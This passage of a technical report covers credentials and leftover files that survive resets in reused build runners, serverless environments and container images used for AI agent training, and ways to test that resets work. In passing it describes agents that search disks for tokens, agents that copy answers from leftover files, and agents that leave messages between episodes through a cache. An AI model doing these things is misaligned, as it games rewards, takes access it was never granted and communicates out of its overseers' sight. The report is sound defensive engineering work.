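| Same machine, kept for many jobs | Readable | Readable |
| Same machine, registered again without a wipe | Readable | Readable |
| Wiped or new machine | Gone | Restored with the cache |

Changing the cache key may not remove the token. Many workflows list shorter fallback keys so that a job can start from a similar cache when the exact one is missing. GitHub then restores the older directory, including the token, and saves it under the new key when the job ends. GitHub deletes caches unused for seven days, but the token has already been copied into the newer cache and could last for months in an active project. This follows from the documented steps, but GitHub does not report a case of it.

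GitHub limits which branches of a project can share a cache, but anyone who can open a pull request (a proposal to change the code) can read the caches of the branch it targets, and GitHub warns users not to put credentials in a cached directory. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that many jobs that outsiders can start can no longer write to the main branch's cache. This prevents an outsider from planting a file that a trusted job will run. The jobs outsiders start can still read the cache, so the change doesn't protect a token already stored there.

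The one large measurement of credentials on build machines comes from an attack. In late 2025, Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading program hidden in software packages, collected secrets from the machines it infected. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding secrets, reports that 59% of these machines were build runners. Its chart covers 6,943 machines, of which 3,074 (44%) held more than ten secrets. These counts do not separate runners from personal computers, or secrets left by an earlier job from secrets the current job needed. They are evidence that build machines are worth attacking, but they can't be used to calculate how often credentials outlive a job.

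Credentials left in a home directory can outlive a job in a reused training container just as they can on a reused build runner. The frequency differs, because build jobs often need credentials to publish software, while an agent fixing a bug may need none. However, some agents search the whole disk, whereas the next job in a company's build system usually runs a colleague's code that doesn't need to search for tokens.

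### What a Lambda environment keeps

AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless platform, runs a customer's function each time a request arrives. Each run, or *invocation*, takes place in an *execution environment* that Lambda may reuse for the next invocation. AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* explains that data can persist between invocations for hours. One process handles successive invocations, so its in-memory variables and open network connections survive. Files in the `/tmp` directory also survive.

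If a serverless function logs in to a database as one user and keeps the connection open, a later request from someone else that reuses the connection runs with the first user's permissions. Deleting every file and erasing the password from memory would not prevent this, because the connection is already logged in. AWS recommends reusing connections and cached files for speed, but advises developers not to store user data or anything else security-related in the environment. It is therefore fine to keep a connection open between requests only if it belongs to the function as a whole rather than to a single user.

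Execution environments are isolated from one another, so one cannot read another's `/tmp`, and by default AWS lets each process only one request at a time. Within an environment, however, AWS notes that the function shares its credentials with any *extensions*, which are add-on programs that run beside it. In an older explanation, AWS said that changing the code always brings a new container, but that developers can never count on a container being reused. A leak may therefore not show up in a short test.

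The word "reset" can mislead here. Dendron's *Lambda foundations*, notes adapted from AWS's developer guide, states that a Lambda reset does not clear `/tmp` before the function initializes again.

Lambda's design suits a customer whose successive requests all run the same trusted code. Training needs isolation between rollouts, because each one runs commands that a model chose. DeepSeek's reusable function-call containers raise the same problem as Lambda's environments. A tool server that stays logged in between episodes would also raise it, even if every agent had a new container.

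### Secrets built into the image

Most of the published frequencies are for a different fault, in which someone builds a secret into an image. That secret is part of the starting state, so it is present after every correct reset, like a leftover in one of DeepSeek's saved environments, and the operator has to rebuild the image to remove it. A token left by an earlier job disappears when the writable layer is deleted, so the operator has to improve the reset instead.

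In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023), Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the largest public library of container images, and from 8,076 private registries that anyone on the internet could reach. They searched the files for patterns typical of secrets and filtered out test keys and examples. They found 55,265 distinct secrets in 28,621 images (8.5%). Of these, 52,107 were private keys, which mostly identify servers, and 3,158 were API secrets, which let a program use an online service.

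Dahlmanns and colleagues did not test the API secrets, for ethical reasons, so they could not establish how many still worked. They found secrets in 9.0% of Docker Hub images and 6.3% of images from private registries, and suggest the difference may be because people who run their own registries know more about security. But they downloaded at most 250 megabytes of randomly chosen layers from each private registry per scan, so part of the difference may come from secrets they missed in the layers they skipped.

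Later counts come mainly from security companies. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a GitGuardian scan of registries that organizations had accidentally exposed. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, looked at one month of uploads. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, chose accounts where a leak would matter most and tested some of the credentials they found. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes the largest scan.

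| Source | What was scanned | Secrets found | Confirmed valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 images | In 28,621 images (8.5%) | API secrets not tested |
| The Hacker News | Exposed private registries; number of images not given | In 18% of images | 15% |
| Morag | Docker Hub uploads in November 2025; total not given | In 10,456 images | No total given |
| Pagani and Ivanov | More than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts | 98,816 possible secrets | 199 |
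| Cloud Native Now | 15 million Docker Hub images | No total given | More than 100,000 secrets |

The two scans covered different registries and probably searched for different things, so the rise from 8.5% to 18% is not a trend. Pagani and Ivanov confirmed 0.2% of their candidates, but more than 50,000 candidates came from seven files of application data, and the pair could test only certain types. The low share therefore doesn't mean that leaked secrets are mostly harmless. All five sources concern public or exposed images, so their rates can't be applied to a developer's private training images.

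Some of the finds are more relevant to training than the rates are. Pagani and Ivanov found a valid GitHub token in an image's `.git/config` file, where Git keeps a repository's settings. Images for coding tasks often contain that file. If whoever built the image copied a private repository using a token in its address, every episode could start with the token. Pagani and Ivanov also found tokens for Artifactory, the kind of package server OpenAI used, that gave access to a company's private packages.

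Deleting the file in a later layer hides it from programs in the container but leaves it in the image. Anyone who can download the image's layers can recover it, including an agent with access to the registry.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting one copy of a credential doesn't stop a service from accepting another, which may be in a cache, a log, a snapshot or a note on a shared server. GitHub removes known secrets from job logs, but its *Compromised runners* warns that a job can get around this by printing a secret in two pieces.

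People often delete an exposed secret without revoking it, which means telling the service to stop accepting it. Morag found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret from their image within two days, but in most cases did not revoke it. GitGuardian rechecked secrets that were valid when it found them in public code in 2022, and 64% still worked four years later. It attributes this to fear of outages, since replacing a credential can break every program that uses it. Both companies sell products for this problem, and neither figure comes from training systems.

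Training could also leave a copy of a credential in the model's weights. If the same token appears in thousands of episodes and agents type it in successful ones, the algorithm rewards producing that exact string. A model could in principle learn the token and use it later in a clean container. There appears to be no public report of this, but if it happened, only revoking the token would help.

Credentials that the platform supplies are even harder to delete. On Amazon's cluster, some of Sandman's containers could request tokens from the cloud machine's metadata service, so an agent whose token had been deleted could request another.

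### Credentials that last for one episode

Before each job begins, GitHub creates a token for it, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which is limited to one repository and expires when the job finishes. If job one had left this token in the home directory, job two would have found it expired. An attacker who steals the token can still use it while the job is running, and GitHub notes that an automated attack needs only a fraction of a second.

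A training system could do the same for each episode. The controller would request a token after the container starts or the snapshot is restored, with permission for only what the task needs, such as reading packages. When the episode ends, the controller would stop the agent's processes, close their connections and revoke the token before the environment goes back into a pool. The token would also need an expiry time, in case the request to revoke it fails.

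Expiry alone can leave many tokens working. DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day come to 34.7 a second. If each had a token valid for an hour and episodes averaged ten minutes, every token would outlive its episode by 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds. The number of working tokens left over from finished episodes at any moment would be

34.7 × 3,000 ≈ 104,000.

If the controller also revoked each token at the end of its episode, and 99% of those revocations succeeded, about 1,000 tokens would remain. The durations and success rate are invented, but they illustrate why an operator would want both measures.

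Shorter token lifetimes also reduce the number of credentials that outlive a job, but a token that expires during an episode can make a package download fail and give a correct solution a reward of 0. A paused episode may need a new token when it resumes. The service that issues tokens also has to keep up when the platform is busiest, and an outage could stop training.

Dahlmanns and colleagues point out that revoking a shared token also cuts off its legitimate users. If each episode has its own token, the operator can cut off one agent without disrupting the others and can see from the service's logs which episode made a request.

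Where possible, the agent should not hold the token at all. Morag recommends supplying secrets when a container starts, for example as environment variables, instead of building them into the image. That keeps them out of the registry, but an agent can print its environment variables with one command. A proxy outside the sandbox can avoid this by adding the token to approved requests, though it is another service to run and secure. The agent can still misuse whatever the proxy allows, but it has no token to leave behind.

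Some services check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Others check a token only when a connection opens, so the controller also has to close open connections. If the token allowed the agent to create a second key, that key may keep working after the token is revoked, so a token for one episode should not include permission to create credentials.

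## How to check that a reset worked

A training team can look for residue directly, by inspecting an environment after a reset, or indirectly, by checking whether rewards change when a new environment replaces a used one. Each of the four tests below uses one of these methods and misses faults that another test can find. All four depend on a written definition of the starting state, because without one nobody can tell whether a difference is a fault.

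### What has to match

The definition should list what must be the same at the start of every episode and what may vary.

| State | Has to match | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Names, contents, permissions and links, including ignored files and Git's own directory | Timestamps, unless a build tool relies on them |
| Packages | Versions and the contents of installed files | Compiled copies rebuilt from the same source |
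| Settings | Environment variables, user account, time zone, network access, processor and memory limits | Host name and network address |
| Processes | Which programs are running and which ports they hold | Process IDs and start times |
| Clock and random seeds | Any date or seed that the task fixes | The current time and all other seeds |
| Shared services | Everything a new episode can read or change | Logs that agents cannot read |

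Some values in the last column have to differ, such as the seeds and IDs of environments cloned from one snapshot.

The easiest way to find differences that a reset check should allow is to start several new environments from the same image and compare them. If they share no writable storage, any differences between them cannot be residue from earlier runs. Someone still has to decide whether each difference is harmless, and each exception should be as narrow as possible. For example, Python's compiled files often differ in their timestamps, but a rule that ignored their whole directory would also ignore a compiled copy of an earlier agent's fix.

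### Comparing a manifest with a baseline

A *manifest* lists everything in the definition of the starting state that a program can record: each file with a hash of its contents, and each package, setting and process. The team records one manifest for the intended starting state and another after a reset, then looks for differences that the definition does not allow.

Software engineers have used the same idea on test suites, where one test can leave something behind that makes a later test fail. Gyori, Shi and colleagues (2015), in *Reliable Testing*, built a tool called PolDet that records the program's shared memory and selected directories before and after each test. They ran it on 6,105 tests from 26 Java projects. It first reported 575 tests that had changed shared memory, and 324 after they told it to ignore certain internal counters, timestamps and generated classes. The researchers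 inspected each of the 324 and judged that 194 could easily affect another test.

About 40% of the 324 remaining reports were false alarms, but the reports were quick to sort because they came from only 46 places in memory. For 43 of those places, the reports were either all real or all false. A training team could review its manifest differences the same way, making one decision per location instead of one per environment.

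PolDet's pollution rates don't apply to agent training. The tests it examined ran in one process and mostly polluted memory, which is lost once all of a container's processes stop. Only eight tests left files behind, all temporary and uniquely named. An agent that installs packages and edits a repository changes far more on disk.

Gyori and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that 78% of polluting tests had polluted from the day a developer added them. This finding probably does carry over to training tasks. If so, checking each task when it is added to the collection would find most of the ones that pollute.

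A manifest misses anything it doesn't list, and a strict comparison can discard many healthy environments, as Sandman's may have done on SWE-Gym.

### Why the check should run from outside

An agent with root access can alter the programs that a check relies on. If the check uses the container's own tools to list files, an altered tool can omit a file from the list. Sandman's helper program runs in the same container as model-written code. Yan and colleagues mount it read-only, but it needs Bash and Python 3, and presumably uses the image's own copies. A patch that changed how Python starts might therefore also change the result of the check. They don't report this happening, and a check run inside the container is still useful for catching accidents.

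Running the check from the host is safer. The host can stop the container's processes, so that nothing changes during the inspection, and then read the writable layer. For a microVM, it can attach a copy of the disk to another machine. The check should fingerprint every file in the writable layer, including those whose modification time has not changed, because an agent with root rights can set that time to any value. PolDet skipped such files to save time, which is reasonable for ordinary software tests.

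Reading from outside the container can also fail. The standard Kubernetes command-line tool sometimes returned only part of the data Yan and colleagues requested but still reported success. A shortened manifest could omit a leftover file, so the checker should also transfer the number of entries and a fingerprint of the whole list, and treat a missing or incomplete answer as a failed reset.

### When the baseline itself is wrong

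Comparing an environment with its baseline shows only whether the two match, so it won't reveal that the image contains the solution or that the team recorded the baseline from a faulty container, as Amazon once did. Recording the baseline from several new containers on different machines makes it less likely that the team will use a faulty one, because a fault in one container makes its recording differ from the others. This doesn't help if the fault is in the image they share.

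The baseline needs its own inspection before anyone uses it. Grading the reference patch and an empty patch shows whether the tests work, but an empty patch does nothing, so it will fail even if the answer is in a temporary directory. Finding that answer requires searching for distinctive lines from the reference patch. Git compresses what it stores, so an ordinary text search would miss lines in its history. The search has to read every stored object through Git, including those that no branch or tag leads to. It could still miss a solution written differently, and trial runs by capable agents are the best additional check for that.

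### Planting markers

The second test is to plant a harmless marker in an environment, reset the environment and check whether the marker is still there. The marker can be a long random string that appears nowhere else. The tester records the string with the place and time it was planted, so that anyone who finds it later can tell where it came from.

The team should use the agent's permissions to plant markers everywhere the agent can write. The markers should include tracked, untracked and ignored files in the repository, an extra Git commit, and files in the package directories, the home and temporary directories, shared memory, and any mounted volume. A sleeping process with a recognizable name tests whether the reset stops programs, and a new line in a shell startup file tests whether it restores settings.

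A test that only adds files checks only whether the reset removes them. A cleanup that deletes unknown files would pass, even if it never restored a file that an agent had deleted. So the test should also delete a file, change a few bytes in another without altering its length, and remove write permission from a directory. Sandman's check doesn't cover directory permissions, so the last change would expose that gap.

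The search has to find every marker before the reset. Otherwise, a clean result afterwards might only mean that the search doesn't work. Yan and colleagues took a similar precaution with their program for checking execution conditions. They deliberately declared the wrong time limit and hash seed for 240 new containers, and the program rejected all of them.

Markers belong in trials separate from training, because an agent in training might notice them, and a marker that survived the reset would itself be residue. The test misses any location where nobody thought to place a marker. It is also poor at detecting leftovers that arise in more complicated ways, such as a module that a build tool regenerates from an old cache after the reset.

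### Testing shared services separately

Inspecting a container cannot reveal a file left on a package server, so shared services need a marker test with two environments. From the first environment, the operator writes a marker through every route available to an agent. The operator then resets or destroys that environment, starts a second one for a different episode, and tries to read the marker from there. Repeating the test with both environments running at once shows whether agents can exchange data during an episode.

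The test should also try to leave markers through ordinary read requests. OpenAI's agents left messages by asking a cache for items with made-up names, and a test that only tried to upload files would have missed this. For a database, the marker can be a new row. For a credential, the marker is the token, which the controller tries to use after the episode ends. The token should be refused.

The team also has to know which services an environment can reach, and a configuration file is weak evidence of this. In a live check at Amazon, all six containers labeled as having no outgoing access reached the internet, because the software that created them had added the label without installing the block. Trying to connect from a container would have exposed the error immediately. The team can find services missing from its list by recording outgoing connections during ordinary episodes, but only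 services that an agent has already tried to reach.

Gyori and colleagues left databases and network storage out of PolDet, partly because earlier studies had found few faults there. They noted that state stored in these places was becoming more important, and it is already important in training systems.

### Grading the same work again

Amazon used shadow grading, which means scoring a second time in a new container. This tests whether anything that survived a reset changed a reward, even if the team doesn't know what survived or where it was.

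Two new containers can also give different results, so the team has to measure that difference first. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, agent program and tasks. Under the strictest setting, which killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, only 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

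Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the cap to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within noise because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased success by almost 4 points while errors fell by another 1.6 points, because agents could install large packages and run demanding tests. In a SWE-bench trial with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

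If reused containers ran under stricter limits than new ones, a difference of this kind would look like damage from residue. Anthropic varied the agents' whole working environment, so its figures overstate the effect on finished patches, but Amazon found in its trials that execution conditions can change the verdicts on those patches too. The team should therefore give both containers the same measured limits and network access, and grade a second sample of patches twice in new containers. Amazon repeated 30% of its gradings in new containers in its six paired runs.

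Counting disagreements is not quite enough. Suppose a patch passes with probability *q* in a new container and *r* in a reused one. The chances that two gradings disagree are

new and new: 2*q*(1 − *q*)

reused and new: *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*).

If a slightly unreliable test passes a patch in a new container with probability *q* = 0.9, two new containers disagree 18% of the time. If residue makes the patch pass every time in a reused container (*r* = 1), the reused and new containers disagree only 10% of the time, so the residue makes grading look more consistent. The residue can still be detected from the direction of the disagreements, because every one is a pass in the reused container and a failure in the new one. If reuse had no effect, both directions would be equally common, and nine or more out of ten disagreements would go in the same direction by chance only about 2% of the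 time.

The team should also vary which grading runs first. If the shadow always runs second, it can pick up something the first grading left on a shared server.

Shadow grading misses faults that both containers share, such as one in the image. It also starts from a finished patch, so it would not show whether the agent had copied the patch from a leftover file.

Rerunning the agent in a new environment would cover that case, but the results vary too much for a small experiment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the model's sampling randomness turned down to zero. At 1.5 points, detecting a one-point effect of residue with 80% probability would take about

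2 × (1.5 × 2.8 / 1)² ≈ 35

complete runs of the benchmark in each kind of environment, where 2.8 is the usual factor for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Replaying an agent's recorded commands in both environments and comparing the output is much cheaper, although a replay cannot show how the agent would have reacted to a leftover file.

### Running tasks in different orders

An order test runs the same work through reused environments in several sequences and checks whether any verdict depends on what ran earlier. The sequence has to vary because, as *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) explains, a test whose result depends only on order gives the same result whenever the order is the same. A benchmark always run from the first task to the last can therefore produce stable but wrong scores.

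*iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam et al., 2019) studied 110 software tests whose results depend on which tests ran before them. 100 were *victims*, which pass alone but fail after another test, the *polluter*, has changed something. The other 10 were *brittles*, which fail alone and pass only after another test has set something up. In training, a victim corresponds to a correct patch that fails because of residue, and a brittle to a wrong patch that passes because of it. The ten-to-one ratio comes from ordinary test suites, and agents that search for leftover answers could produce many more false passes.

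The polluter is usually easy to find, because 91 of the 100 victims had only one known polluter, and only three polluters were combinations of more than one test. The study's tool runs part of the earlier test sequence before the victim, keeps a part that still makes the victim fail, and repeats the process on that part. If one of 811 earlier tasks in WebArena had polluted the last task, repeatedly halving the list would find it in about ten rounds.

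Noticing the problem in the first place is harder, because other tests can repair the damage. Shi and colleagues call these *cleaners*, and 48 of the 100 victims had at least one. In a random order, the victim fails only if the polluter comes before it with no cleaner in between. With *c* cleaners, the chance of this is

1 / (*c* + 2).

Running tests in random order can miss state left behind by one test, because another test, called a cleaner, may remove that state before the affected test, called the victim, runs. With no cleaners, half of all random orders expose the fault. With ten cleaners, only one order in twelve does, and the victims that had cleaners had 10.6 on average. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) relies on an earlier finding that 20 random orders are enough to detect most flaky tests, but 20 orders would still have an 18% chance of missing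 a fault with ten cleaners.

Brittles are even harder to expose by shuffling. In the study, an average of 40 other tests could make each brittle pass. If any of 40 other episodes could leave the answer to a task on a server, only one random order in 41 would put the task before all of them and so expose the fault. Running each task alone in a new environment exposes it at once, so the order test should start with those runs.

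For coding tasks, short sequences are the most useful. Grading the reference patch and then an empty patch in the same container tests for false passes, because the empty patch can pass only if something from the solution remained. Grading a deliberately broken patch and then the reference patch tests for false failures. Longer sequences matter mainly when different tasks share an environment or a service.

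Running tasks in different orders does not reveal residue that affects none of the current tasks. Gyori and colleagues describe a test in Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, that changed a shared setting without causing any failure. Developers later added a second test that read the setting, and this test passed until a new version of Java changed the order in which the tests ran. Comparing the state before and after the first test would have revealed the change immediately, while reordering the original suite would have found nothing.

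These results are also a reason not to dismiss a disagreement as a flaky test. The iDFlakies tool traced 50.5% of the flaky tests in its study to test order, according to *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025). A better reset between tests might have prevented many of those failures.

### The combined procedure

The tests fit together as follows. Inspections run from the host, and "new" means an environment that no episode has used.

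```
# When a task joins the collection
baseline = inspect(new environment)
allowed  = reviewed differences among several new environments
search the image and its Git history for the solution
require: reference patch passes and empty patch fails

# Before using a reset method, and after every change to it
for each task in a sample:
    plant markers in an environment and its shared services
    require: the search finds every marker
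    reset the environment
    if any marker remains, or inspect(environment) differs
       from baseline in a way not in allowed:
        reject the reset method

for each order (alone, forward, backward, several random):
    grade known patches in reused environments
    if a verdict differs from the one in a new environment:
        repeat both gradings, then halve the sequence
        to find the cause

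# During training
after every reset:
    if inspect(environment) differs from baseline
       in a way not in allowed:
        remove the environment from use
for a random sample of patches:
    grade again in a new environment
for another random sample:
    grade twice in new environments
if the two samples differ by more than chance:
    stop reuse and keep the environments for inspection
```

Keeping the suspect environments gives the team a chance to find the cause, which Amazon did not have with its faulty container.

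### How many clean trials are enough

A run of trials without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each reset fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*. For Sandman's 86 task instances, it is about 3.4%, as Yan and colleagues report.

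They graded 787 patches on those instances, and using 787 in the formula would give 0.38%, which looks nine times better. But gradings of one instance share an image, a test suite and many of the same side effects. If an instance's tests leave a harmful file that the reset misses, they will probably do so every time, and if they never leave one, nine gradings reveal little more than one. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

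effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of gradings per instance and ρ is the correlation between them. With about nine gradings per instance and ρ = 0.5, the 787 gradings are worth about 155 independent ones, and the bound is 1.9%. With ρ = 1 they are worth 86. A set of results with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count instances.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the resets the team cares about. A bound from planted markers applies only to those markers, and a bound from one collection of tasks may not hold for another. A team that trains on a fixed collection can test every task in it, but it can't test patches that no model has written yet.

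Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 resets fail takes 29,956 independent trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. On a platform like DeepSeek's, which creates about 3 million environments a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 300 faulty resets a day if every environment came from a reset. Showing that the platform averages less than one faulty reset a day would take about 9 million trials with no failures, as many as the number of environments it creates in three days.

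How much harm 300 faulty resets a day do depends on the tasks, because false passes do the most harm on tasks the model almost never solves. If every faulty reset produced a false pass, about 9% of passes would be false on a task the model solves once in 1,000 attempts.

Large platforms can collect the evidence quickly. Rechecking 1% of 3 million environments a day gives 30,000 trials, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000, provided the trials are independent and the check can detect the fault. A single training run at Amazon used about 26,000 environments, so a smaller team might recheck every environment in a run and still have too few trials. Such a team would do better to compare a manifest after every reset and use its limited shadow grading to estimate how often that comparison misses something that changes a verdict.
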